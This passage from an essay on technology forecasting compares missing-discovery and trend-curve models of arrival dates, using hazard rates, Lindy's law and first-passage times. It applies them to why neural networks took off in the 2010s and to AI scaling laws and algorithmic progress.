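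This combination is common in AI Impacts' data. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterward and stop relying on the old trend.

The faster progress does not always last. The brightness of artificial light increased by about half a percent a year until the 1940s, then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years, mostly because of lasers. By contrast, the Pyramid of Djoser was the first of five record-breaking pyramids built within about a century, after which nobody built anything taller for almost 4,000 years.

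Superconductors followed the second pattern. If the record had kept rising by 5.7 K a year from 1993, it would have reached room temperature around 2021. Instead, the record at normal pressure stayed at about 133 K, or −220°F (AZoM, *New Mercury Based Material Achieves Highest Temperature for Zero Resistance*, 2026). It lasted 33 years, according to Parolari's *Llevamos más de un siglo soñando con transportar electricidad sin perder energía* (2026). Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues then reported 151 K in a mercury-based member of the same copper family (*Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, 2026). They put the material under pressure, then released the pressure in a way that preserved a state the material would not normally keep. From 1993 to 2026 the record rose by an average of about 0.55 K a year, close to the pace before 1986.

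## How each model spreads probability over arrival dates

Both models leave a lot of room for error, so it is better to give a probability for each possible arrival date than to give a single date. The missing-component model usually spreads the probability over many decades. The curve model concentrates it around the year when the trend should reach the threshold, and does so more tightly the better the forecaster knows the trend and the threshold.

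### One discovery with a known hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. In the simplest version of the missing-component model, the technology needs one discovery, whose hazard rate λ never changes. The chance that the discovery is still missing after t years is

S(t) = e^(−λt)

The median wait is 0.69/λ, so a hazard rate of about 3.5% a year gives a median of 20 years. The discovery then has a 29% chance of arriving within ten years and a 75% chance within forty. The average wait is longer, at 29 years, because a few waits are very long.

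The probability of arrival in a given year is highest at the start and halves every twenty years. The most likely year is therefore always the next one, although the chance of arrival in that year is only about 3.4%.

When the hazard rate is constant, the median remaining wait also doesn't depend on how long people have already waited. If it starts at twenty years and twenty years pass without the discovery, it is still twenty years. A well-informed forecaster would therefore say, decade after decade, that the technology is twenty years away, though critics like to mock such forecasts.

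### When nobody knows the hazard rate

Physicists can measure the hazard rate of a radioactive atom by watching millions of them decay. Nobody can do this for a discovery that happens only once. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, works out what follows if the hazard rate is constant but unknown, and every value from zero up to some maximum K is equally likely. Averaging the survival curves for all these values gives

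S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

After a long enough wait the exponential term is negligible, and survival falls in proportion to 1/t. So if a years have passed without the event, the chance of waiting at least t more years is

a / (a + t)

The median remaining wait is a, the same as the wait so far, but the average is infinite. The event has a one in four chance of coming within a/3 years and a one in four chance of taking more than 3a. For a discovery that people have sought for twenty years, those figures are about 7 and 60 years, and the chance of waiting more than another 180 is 10%.

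The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot called this pattern Lindy's law, after an anecdote about predicting how long comedians' careers would last. The expected wait can keep getting longer even though the hazard rate is constant, because the forecaster doesn't know the rate and each year without an arrival is evidence against the higher values. After twenty years the forecaster's best estimate is about 5% a year, and after forty it is 2.5%.

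Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, reach the same formula by starting from Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 2) after n failures. They imagine a region with no earthquakes for ten years and ask how likely another quiet decade is. The rule gives two thirds if a trial is a decade, but 11/21, or 52%, if a trial is a year. The answer shouldn't depend on the choice of unit. As the trials get shorter, it approaches one half, which is what a/(a + t) gives when a and t are both ten years.

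The astrophysicist Richard Gott used similar reasoning when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, eight years after it was built. He had no reason to think that he was visiting at a special point in its history, so he predicted that it would last for another third to three times its current age, or 2.66 to 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

For dormant technologies, the forecast depends heavily on when one starts counting the years without success. A forecaster in 1900 who counted from Leonardo da Vinci's sketches of flying machines would have predicted about four more centuries without an aeroplane. Counting from about 1880, when engines first had enough power for their weight, would have given a median of twenty more years. The Wright brothers flew in 1903. The later starting point is better, but it is much easier to choose now than it was in 1900.

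The formula also performs badly early in a search. After one year of unsuccessful search, it gives a 50% chance of success within the next year, which is absurd for a hard problem. Sevilla and Erdil warn that it in effect assumes one imaginary success, which makes very low hazard rates unlikely. They recommend more informative assumptions where prior knowledge suggests a long wait. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* does this for AI.

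### Several missing components

Suppose a technology needs three discoveries, each with a constant hazard rate and an average wait of ten years. If researchers can't start on one discovery until they have made the previous one, the total wait averages 30 years, with a standard deviation of about 17 years.

If researchers can look for all three components at once, the average wait falls to about 18 years. The first success comes after 3.3 years on average, the second after another 5, and the last after another 10.

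Unlike a single discovery, a set of three has a most likely arrival date. If each takes 10 years on average, that date is 20 years away when they come in sequence and 11 when they come in parallel. A single discovery with an average wait of 30 years has a 28% chance of arriving within ten years, while three in sequence with the same total average have only an 8% chance, because all three would have to come early. A forecaster who believes that several discoveries are still needed should therefore give little probability to the near future, even if each could come at any time.

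### A cost that wanders towards a threshold

For the curve model, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, add chance to Moore's law. The logarithm of cost falls by an average amount μ each year, plus or minus a random amount with standard deviation σ:

log cost this year = log cost last year − μ + noise

Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Nagy and colleagues had instead fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost and treated departures from it as temporary. In a random walk, the effect of a bad year is permanent. If cost usually falls by 10% a year, a year in which it ends up 15% higher than expected delays every later cost reduction by a year and a half.

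The date when a fluctuating trend first reaches a threshold is its first-passage time. Write L for the gap between the logarithms of today's cost and the threshold cost. The probability density of the first-passage time, which *First-passage time distribution of a Brownian motion* (2023) traces to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger in 1915, is

f(t) = L / (σ√(2πt³)) × e^(−(L − μt)² / (2σ²t))

The mean is L/μ, which is how long the journey would take without noise, and the variance is Lσ²/μ³.

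In Farmer and Lafond's figures for solar modules, the logarithm of cost falls by 0.10 a year, which lowers cost by roughly 10%, and the yearly noise is 0.15. If cost has to fall tenfold, L is 2.3 and the mean first-passage time is 23 years, with a standard deviation of about 7. The probability density is almost zero in the first decade, peaks at about 20 years, and has a slightly longer tail on the late side. Half of the probability falls between years 18 and 27.

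The table compares this with the missing-component cases. The figures are chances that the technology will have arrived by each date.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One discovery, known hazard rate, median 20 years | 16% | 29% | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| One discovery, unknown hazard rate, 20 years already spent | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Three discoveries in sequence, 10 years each | 1% | 8% | 32% | 76% | 99% |
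| Three discoveries in parallel, 10 years each | 6% | 25% | 65% | 95% | Over 99% |
| Tenfold fall in cost at solar's pace | Under 0.1% | 0.4% | 38% | 98% | Over 99% |

The medians in the first, second and last rows are within two years of one another, but the chance of arrival within ten years is about one in three in two of those rows and almost zero in the other. A government deciding whether to prepare for arrival within that time could not learn this from the median alone.

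The rate of improvement affects the spread of arrival dates as well as the expected date. At the pace and noise that Farmer and Lafond measured for transistors, a tenfold fall in cost takes between four and six years in most cases. For aluminium it takes 115 years on average, with a standard deviation of 43.

### Why the real uncertainty is wider

The standard deviation of 7 years assumes that the forecaster knows the true rate of improvement. In practice it has to be estimated from past data. If the forecaster has m years of past changes, the variance of the forecast error τ years ahead is proportional to

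τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future noise and the second from error in the measured rate, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies by hindcasting, as Nagy and colleagues had done. They measured each rate over five years and forecast up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts. Errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the formula predicts, but they were larger than it predicts. The model matched them only after it allowed good and bad years to cluster, so that one slow year tends to follow another. Progress more than eleven years ahead tended to be a little slower than forecast.

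With 33 years of solar prices, allowing for clustering and for error in the measured rate raises the uncertainty in the example from about 7 years of progress to about 13. With only five years of prices, the uncertainty would be about 22 years, roughly as long as the wait. Switching to Wright's law would not help much. Lafond and colleagues found that when one law's forecast is badly wrong, the other's is usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

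We can now check the solar forecast against a decade of prices. In 2013 modules cost $0.82 a watt, and Farmer and Lafond gave about a 5% chance that they would cost at least that much in 2030. Their figures imply a middle forecast for 2025 of about 25 cents in 2013 money, with a 95% range from about 5 cents to $1.27. The actual price at the end of 2025 was 9 cents, or roughly 7 cents in 2013 money, which is within the range but close to the bottom. Solar reached 10 cents earlier than the middle forecast implied.

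Uncertainty about the threshold can matter even more. A forecaster who thinks cost must fall tenfold when it must fall a hundredfold will predict arrival 23 years too early. If the required fall could be anything from nothing to a hundredfold, with each doubling equally likely, the probability of arrival is spread evenly over the next 46 years. The forecast then has no peak and looks much more like one for a missing discovery.

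Researchers measure an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. In an interview summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80000_Hours, 2026), Ord pointed out that even if the trend in time horizons continues perfectly, nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

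The threshold can also move. Farmer and Lafond considered a rival that costs a third as much as solar and on average gets no cheaper, and found that solar should catch up in about 11 years. But if the rival's cost falls too, the gap closes only at the difference between the two rates. A technology that improves 10% a year and must close a tenfold gap will take 38 years instead of 23 if its rival improves 4% a year. New chipmaking machines had this problem in the 1990s because the older generation kept improving.

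### What a year without the technology teaches

A decade in which the technology does not arrive can shorten or lengthen the median remaining wait, depending on the model. The next table gives this wait at each point for a forecaster who knows only that the technology has not yet arrived.

| | At the start | After 10 empty years | After 20 empty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One discovery, known hazard rate | 20 | 20 | 20 |
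| One discovery, unknown hazard rate, 20 years already spent at the start | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Three discoveries in sequence | 27 | 18 | 14 |
| Tenfold fall in cost at solar's pace | 22 | 12 | 6 |

The remaining wait for all three discoveries gets shorter over time because some of them have probably been made in the meantime. This holds only if the forecaster can't tell whether they have been made. If the forecaster knows that none has been made after twenty years, the median wait is another 27 years, the same as at the start.

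Each failure in a search through a fixed list also shortens the expected wait for success. Suppose chemists know that one of 10,000 compounds will work, and they test 500 a year. The search must end within twenty years, so after ten years without success the median remaining wait is five years. Ord makes a related point about Lindy's law, which stops applying over long periods if the hazard rate is certain to be above some minimum. But researchers can rarely be sure that the answer is on their list.

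Under the curve model, a forecaster who knows a technology's price learns little from the fact that it has not yet arrived. If its cost has fallen on schedule for ten years, it is ten years closer. If its cost has stayed flat, the wait is as long as before, and the forecaster should also lower the estimated rate of decline. The forecaster should be surprised if cost reaches the threshold and still nobody finds the product worth using. In that case, either the threshold was wrong or the technology also lacks something the cost figures left out.

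Failure in research is harder to interpret. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026), an economist's model of research, describes a solver who tries one approach after another without knowing which are sound or whether the problem is easy or hard. One of Wu's examples is an AI researcher who doesn't know which model architecture to use or at what scale a property might appear. This example roughly combines the two models' uncertainties.

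For example, suppose an approach has an even chance of being sound, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A sound approach succeeds at a rate of 20% a year if the problem is easy and 2% if it is hard. At first, the chance of success in the next year is about 5%. After ten years of failure with one approach, the chance that it is sound has fallen from 50% to 32%, and the chance that the problem is hard has risen from 50% to 62%. Another year on the same approach has a 1.4% chance of success, compared with 4.1% for a new approach. The new approach's chance is below the original 5% because the first approach's failure is evidence that the problem is hard.

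Wu shows that the best strategy is to alternate between new approaches and ones abandoned earlier. If the difficulty were known, there would be no reason to go back. So when researchers return to an old idea, it doesn't necessarily mean their field has run out of ideas.

### When research effort grows

A constant hazard rate is plausible only if researchers keep searching equally hard. In economists' models of patent races, which *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) traces to papers published in 1979 and 1980, a firm that invests more has a higher hazard rate. The version in *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) gives the chance of discovery by time t as

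1 − e^(−ρ(x)t)

where x is the firm's investment. The hazard rate ρ rises with investment, but by less and less. The rates of competing firms add up, so for the first discovery by anyone, ten independent teams are as good as one team with ten times the hazard rate. Teams that all pursue the same flawed approach are not independent, however.

Suppose the hazard rate starts at 3.5% a year, as in the first example, and rises in proportion to yearly research effort. If effort grows 5% a year, the median wait falls from 20 years to 14. At 10% growth it is 11 years, and at 20% it is 8. The median falls by less if doubling effort less than doubles the hazard rate. Growth also creates a peak in the distribution, which is about nine years away when effort grows 20% a year, so a forecast with a peak doesn't necessarily come from the curve model.

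If effort instead shrinks by 10% a year from the same start, the discovery has less than a 30% chance of ever being made. The technology may then stay dormant, like a product whose factories close under Wright's law.

These figures again assume that the forecaster knows how hard the problem is. Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, measures difficulty by the total effort needed and treats even its order of magnitude as unknown. If x is the least effort that might be enough and y the most, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is

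log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Each doubling of total effort is then equally likely to bring success. If a problem might take anything from 1,000 to a million years of researchers' time, that range contains about ten doublings, and each has a 10% chance. If the first five bring nothing, each of the remaining five has a 20% chance.

The forecast dates depend on how fast effort grows. If researchers do the same amount of work every year, doubling twenty years of effort takes another twenty, and the forecast behaves much like Lindy's law. If total effort grows exponentially, it doubles at equal intervals. In the simplest case, with no upper limit on difficulty, the hazard rate per year is then constant. The expected wait therefore stays the same through decades of failure if the field keeps growing steadily, but begins to lengthen if its funding stops growing.

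Ord finds that Lindy's law can still hold when the hazard rate grows. If the rate rises in proportion to the time since the search began, and only its scale is unknown, the median remaining wait after twenty years without an arrival is about 8 years, and it gets longer with each further year without one. If the rate grows exponentially, the law no longer holds.

Cotton-Barratt notes two limits of the approach. Some problems are impossible to solve. In other cases, researchers can see that they are not close to a solution, so they should assign a lower probability to success in the next month than a smooth formula implies.

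### Putting both models in one forecast

A forecaster who doesn't know which model applies can give each a weight and take the weighted average of their probabilities. As time passes, Bayes' rule increases the weight of whichever model made the observed wait more likely.

Suppose the weights start equal. The curve model puts 98% of its probability within the next ten years, and the missing-component model has a constant hazard rate and a median of 20 years. The combined chance of arrival within ten years is 64%. If ten years pass and nothing arrives, the curve model had given that outcome a 2% chance and the missing-component model had given it 71%. The weight of the missing-component model becomes

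0.71 / (0.71 + 0.02) = 97%

The chance of arrival in the following ten years is now about 31%, and the median wait is 19 years, so the technology looks further away than it did a decade earlier. The curve model alone would imply that it had come closer, and a model with a single missing discovery and a known hazard rate would imply that it was exactly as far away as before. This pattern underlies Ord's remark in the same interview that further conceptual breakthroughs may be necessary if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s.

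The 97% weight on the missing-component model depends mostly on how much probability the curve forecast put on arrival within ten years. If that had been 80% instead of 98%, the weight would have risen only to 78%. Few curves justify 98%, because a technology with solar's rate of improvement and noise would need a cost already within about 30% of the threshold. A technology that improves as fast as transistors did could justify 98% with a tenfold gap, if the forecaster knew the threshold.

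The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the trend holds but the threshold is much further away. Suppose the forecaster gives 50% to a missing component, 40% to the curve with the near threshold, and 10% to a curve that must fall ten times further. After ten years without an arrival, the probabilities are 77% for the missing component, 22% for the distant threshold and about 2% for the near one. A modest initial doubt about the threshold therefore takes a substantial share of the probability that would otherwise go to a missing component.

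By tracking the cost, forecasters can often tell these explanations apart before the ten years are over. If the cost has stalled above the threshold, the trend has failed. If it has passed the threshold and the technology still isn't useful, they have to find out whether more improvement of the same kind helps. Arrival dates alone would not distinguish the explanations, even with many technologies to compare. *First-passage time distribution of a Brownian motion* shows that random processes other than a steady drift can produce exactly the same distribution of waiting times.

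## Why neural networks waited until the 2010s

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes on a result. A training procedure adjusts the weights to make the outputs more accurate. Frank Rosenblatt built an early one, the perceptron, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in 1957. Neural networks had a few uses over the next half-century, such as reading handwritten digits, but most AI researchers preferred other methods. That changed after 2012, when a network called AlexNet won the annual ImageNet photo-recognition contest. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

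### Cheaper computing and chips made for games

Rosenblatt himself named the obstacle that the curve model would pick out. He wrote in 1960 that as a network gained connections, "the burden on a conventional digital computer soon becomes excessive". Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, quote this remark and put the improvement in hardware over the following decades at about 50,000-fold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates how many arithmetic operations went into training each of these networks:

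| Network | Year | Task | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron Mark I | 1957 | Telling simple patterns apart | 690 thousand |
| Back-propagation network | 1986 | Small demonstration problems | 670 million |
| Digit network | 1989 | Reading handwritten postcodes | 1.5 trillion |
| Neural language model | 2000 | Predicting the next word | 6,300 trillion |
| AlexNet | 2012 | Sorting photographs into 1,000 categories | 470,000 trillion |
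| Transformer | 2017 | Translating sentences | 7.4 million trillion |

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 machine learning systems. Training compute, the total computation used to train a system, doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law, and about every six months after that. Growth sped up without a sudden jump in compute. This fits the curve model well, since the cost of training stayed roughly level while hardware improved, and spending rose sharply once the networks had become useful.

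Part of the hardware came from the video game industry. A graphics processing unit (GPU) draws a game by doing the same simple arithmetic on many pixels at once. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which can be split up in the same way. In 2006 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use its GPUs for other work. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) recounts that by 2009 Rajat Raina and colleagues had trained a network on GPUs up to 70 times faster than on ordinary processors. Thompson and colleagues put other early gains lower, at 5 to 15 times initially and more than 35 times by 2012.

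*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes several special-purpose machines that researchers built in the 1980s and 1990s. Most suited the logic programs then in fashion, and the few neural-network chips died out because each new version was too expensive to develop without a consumer market. Gamers' purchases later funded the development of GPUs, which happened to suit neural networks, much as chipmakers had paid for the silicon that solar manufacturers used.

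AlexNet took five to six days to train on two gaming GPUs. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* suggests that its results could be improved "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". AlexNet also depended on a new supply of data. Earlier collections of labelled images held tens of thousands of pictures, while ImageNet's organisers had used online workers to label 15 million, of which the contest used 1.2 million for training.

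GPUs seem to have mattered more for increasing the number of people who could train large neural networks than for making that training possible. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, training AlexNet on an ordinary processor would have taken well over a month, which is slow but not impossible. In 2012, the same year as AlexNet, Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same with two cores and four GPUs.

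Two language models from 2007 on Epoch AI's list are harder to reconcile with the curve model. Each used more computing than AlexNet did, one of them about three times as much, on 1,500 processors. They worked by counting how often sequences of words occurred and were not neural networks. So at least one wealthy organisation had enough computing to train AlexNet five years before it appeared, but used that computing for something else.

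### Ideas that arrived late

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert explained in 1969 that a perceptron with a single layer of adjustable weights cannot learn even the rule "one or the other, but not both". A network with more layers can, but training it requires a way to work out how much each weight in the hidden layers contributed to a mistake. Backpropagation does this by starting from the error at the output and applying the chain rule of calculus backwards, layer by layer. Hooker dates its invention to 1963 and two reinventions to 1976 and 1988, and it came into general use in the mid-1980s. Since several people found it independently, it was probably not very hard to find, and it seems more likely that few people yet had a reason to want it.

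Backpropagation alone did not make deep networks work. It corrects each layer by working backward from the output, multiplying the correction by the slopes of the units it passes through. The S-shaped unit that many researchers then used has a slope of at most a quarter. Across ten layers, the slopes alone can shrink the correction to a millionth of its size, so the early layers barely learn. For decades the accepted view was that networks with many layers were too hard to train, according to *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024).

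The remedies look simple now. Researchers learned to choose the random starting weights so that signals neither fade nor explode as they pass through the network. They also replaced the S-shaped unit with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, x) and so has a slope of exactly 1 for any positive input. In a test by Krizhevsky and colleagues, a small network with ReLUs reached a given accuracy in a sixth of the training steps it needed with S-shaped units. The team also used dropout, then a new technique, which switches off a random half of the units in a layer at each training step to keep the network from memorising its examples. They reported that the network overfitted badly without it.

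It is hard to call any one of these the missing component. Krizhevsky and colleagues measured several of their smaller tricks separately, and each lowered the error by about one percentage point or less, while they won by almost eleven points. They did not measure ReLUs or dropout this way on the full contest data.

For language, the late idea was attention. The recurrent networks used for text processed one word at a time and kept a running summary, so they could lose information from earlier in a long sentence and could not make full use of a GPU. Attention lets a network draw on all the earlier words and give more weight to the relevant ones. In 2017 a Google team built the transformer, which relies on attention and processes all the words of a training passage at once. *Language Models* (2023) says that researchers abandoned older designs largely because those designs used GPUs poorly.

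The gap between old and new designs depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Somebody who had tried a transformer on a small computer in 1997 might have seen little reason to prefer it.

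### Rebuilding a network from 1989

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran a more direct test in 2022. He rebuilt the 1989 digit network and trained it on a laptop in 90 seconds, where Yann LeCun and colleagues had needed three days on a workstation. He kept the original design, with 9,760 adjustable weights, and the same number of training images, 7,291, each 16 by 16 pixels. The original images are probably lost, so he shrank some from a newer collection. LeCun's group had reported a 5.0% error rate on new digits, and Karpathy's copy got 4.09%.

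He then added modern methods one after another, without enlarging the network:

| Version of the 1989 network | Errors on new digits |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's copy | 4.09% |
| + modern error measure | 4.38% |
| + modern optimiser | 3.59% |
| + slightly shifted copies of the images | 2.19% |
| + dropout and ReLUs | 1.59% |
| Original methods, seven times the images | 2.74% |
| All the modern methods, seven times the images | 1.25% |

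Modern methods cut the errors by about 60%, and more data alone cut them by a third. The extra images helped much less once the modern methods were in place. Karpathy did not measure the effect of a larger network, but he judged that most further gains would have to come from one, and that in 1989 he would soon have needed a bigger computer.

The better methods would have run on the 1989 workstation, though training would have taken about twelve days instead of three. So small networks were held back by missing ideas rather than by a lack of computing power. But the test covers only one tiny task, and cutting the error rate from 4% to 1.6% would have improved a postcode reader without making neural networks good at recognising photographs. Karpathy also found that ReLUs alone gave this network no substantial gain. They mainly help larger networks, which may be why nobody was pressing for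 them in 1989.

Karpathy also knew in advance which methods were worth trying. At three days a run, a researcher with one workstation could have tested about 120 variants in a year, while the same number takes three hours on the laptop.

Later methods also reduced the compute needed to match AlexNet, which fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019 according to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). At its pre-2010 growth rate, training compute would take almost ten years to grow 44-fold and about nine to grow 35-fold, the speed-up from GPUs. Better ideas could therefore have brought AlexNet forward by about as much as GPUs did. However, researchers found those ideas after 2012, when they had far more compute for experiments.

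### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Ordinary processors fetch data from memory through a narrow channel and handle instructions largely in sequence, so they are poorly suited to multiplying the large matrices that neural networks rely on. LISP and Prolog, the popular AI programming languages, favoured logical rules. Hooker argues that this helps explain why rule-based AI stayed in fashion for so long while neural networks looked like a failure. LeCun (2019) likewise writes in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available tools greatly influenced the field.

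Hooker admits that the argument is hard to test, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. Researchers also have some influence over hardware design. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) makes this point and advises them to write algorithms for machines that are not yet common. That would have been poor advice in 1990, when too few people wanted neural-network chips to support a manufacturer, but it is more useful now that chipmakers design for AI.

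The hardware lottery may also have continued with the transformer. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built around transformers could lock in a design that is merely convenient. *Single Headed Attention RNN* (2019), which defends a recurrent design, argues that if the field concentrates on huge models, it will mostly improve huge models, even if other approaches might have worked.

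If this is right, the two models are linked in the case of AI. Cheaper computing makes discoveries more likely in any given year, because researchers can run more experiments. It also makes some discoveries more valuable, because ideas like ReLUs and the transformer help mainly at scale. MIT FutureTech argues that the remaining ideas might have come sooner if earlier researchers had had more computing and data. The dates when components like backpropagation, ReLUs and attention arrived may therefore partly reflect the falling price of computing.

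### Could a rich laboratory have built a language model in 1990?

Whether anyone could have paid for the computing in 1990 depends on the model. MIT FutureTech's cost estimates for 1946 and 2012 imply that computing got cheaper by an average of about 34% a year. If the decline was steady, the computing for a model of today's size would have cost about $110 trillion in 1990, close to the world's current annual economic output. The computing for GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that could write passable paragraphs, would have cost about $2 billion. The actual bill would have been several times higher, because the estimates spread the price of a machine over seven years or more, but a large government could have paid it.

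The best argument that a model like GPT-2 could have been built around 1990, given enough computing power, is that the other components were available or within reach. Claude Shannon had described predicting text from the preceding words in 1948, backpropagation was in use, and in 1990 Jeffrey Elman proposed training recurrent networks to predict the next word. Little text was in digital form, but GPT-2 learned from only about 40 gigabytes, which a thousand typists could have copied from books in a year. A laboratory with thousands of times more computing power than its rivals might also have discovered attention, or found that it could manage without it.

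For 1990, "no" is the better answer, because this last step depends on buying a discovery, which the budget test does not allow. The 1990 laboratory had neither the transformer nor the LSTM. At 2017 levels of computing, LSTMs needed about 77 times as much compute as transformers, so even with LSTMs the bill would have been around $160 billion. Elman's simpler networks were even harder to train on long passages.

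By 2005 it was much less clear that a lack of computing power was the obstacle. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight calculates that BlueGene/L, a $290 million supercomputer built for a nuclear weapons laboratory, could have trained GPT-2 in about 41 days. With LSTMs the same job would have taken more than eight years, or one year on nine such machines if engineers could have spread the work that widely. By 2012 computing was no longer an obstacle even for much larger models. Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, find that 16 million of the GPUs used for AlexNet, costing about $5 billion, could have done more computing in three months than was later needed to train GPT-4.

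Nobody tried to build a good language model earlier because, dynomight argues, nobody knew it would work. When the United States decided in 1961 to land on the moon, engineers understood roughly what the job required. In 2000, no one could have said how much a good language model would cost or how well it would work, so a rich patron would have had no plan to fund. As computing got cheaper, small experiments gave promising results, which attracted more people and money. Dynomight calls the point debatable but thinks that people with 2005 computers would have built a useful text generator before 2018 if they had known only that 10²¹ operations were enough to train one.

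## How much of recent AI progress is curve and how much is step

Since about 2020, researchers have used scaling laws to estimate how good a language model they can train for a given sum of money. These are measured relationships in which a model's error falls as its training compute, data and size grow, and they have almost the same mathematical form as Wright's law.

### Scaling laws beside Wright's law

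A language model learns by predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. Its error, which researchers call the loss, is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. If its builders balance its size and its training data sensibly, the loss follows

L = E + A · C^(−α)

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. E is a floor, because even a perfect reader can't always guess the next word.

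In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT measured an α of 0.093 for small transformers. They cite a value of 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained much larger models on different text in 2022. The table compares these figures with the usual ones for manufactured goods.

| | Wright's law | Scaling law |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | c = c₀ · x^(−α) | L − E = A · C^(−α) |
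| What falls | Unit cost | Error above the floor |
| What has to grow | Cumulative production | Compute used in one training run |
| Typical α | 0.32 | 0.09 to 0.15 |
| Fall with each doubling | 20% | 6% to 10% |
| Growth needed to halve it | 9-fold | 90-fold to 1,700-fold |

In both laws, steady improvement requires an input that grows exponentially, so Sahal's identity also applies to AI. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, error above the floor falls by 12% to 20% a year, at least as fast as the price of solar modules has fallen.

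The input is harder to supply in AI than in manufacturing. A factory making its millionth solar module keeps the experience it gained from the earlier ones, which it has already sold. A laboratory usually trains a bigger model from scratch, so it needs the whole of the larger budget for a single run. The formula for a model's loss also has a floor, E, which Wright's formula lacks, although some wind farm costs do not fall. Estimates of E for web text range from about 1.7 to 2.0, and a model whose loss is close to E has little left to gain from more compute, at least on this measure.

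Scaling laws are better founded than learning rates in one respect. Nordhaus doubted learning rates because low prices may raise production, rather than production lowering prices. That problem doesn't arise when a researcher trains a dozen models with different amounts of compute and compares their errors, because the researcher chose the compute. Within the range researchers have tested, more compute does cause lower error, though that doesn't settle whether lower error makes a model more useful.

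### How fast the inputs grow

The figure of 4.1-fold a year comes from a 2024 estimate for notable AI models. Spending has grown more slowly because hardware has become cheaper. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown at a similar pace, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 after a faster surge in 2023, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

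These rates can't all continue. Suppose the largest training run uses 1% of the computing power available to the industry. If the run grows 4.1-fold a year and the supply 2.5-fold, the run will need all of it in a little over nine years, and long before then it would leave too little for customers. Once training compute can grow only as fast as the supply, a model with an α of 0.093 improves by 8% a year instead of 12%, so progress would slow even if no component were missing.

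Algorithmic progress, which lets models reach the same performance with less compute, adds to the growth in hardware. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language had halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year. Prices have fallen even faster. In 2025 Cottier and colleagues found that the price of matching a fixed benchmark score was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The fastest declines were the most recent, so they may not last.

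### Where algorithmic progress came from

Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain in about a decade. To find out which inventions produced it, Gundlach and colleagues trained three kinds of small language model on web text: a present-day transformer, the same transformer with four components returned to roughly their 2017 versions, and an LSTM, the older recurrent design. The models had between about 1.6 million and 29 million adjustable weights, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

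The team first changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from moving from the LSTM to the transformer, would give a 21.7-fold improvement, but the complete modern model was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

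The exponent α measures how quickly each design improved with scale. The older transformer had an α of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's 0.093, so seven years of refinements had lowered the line without making it steeper. The LSTM's α was only 0.067, so the transformer's advantage over it grows with scale, roughly doubling with each tenfold increase in compute. Extrapolating to a typical compute budget for 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage.

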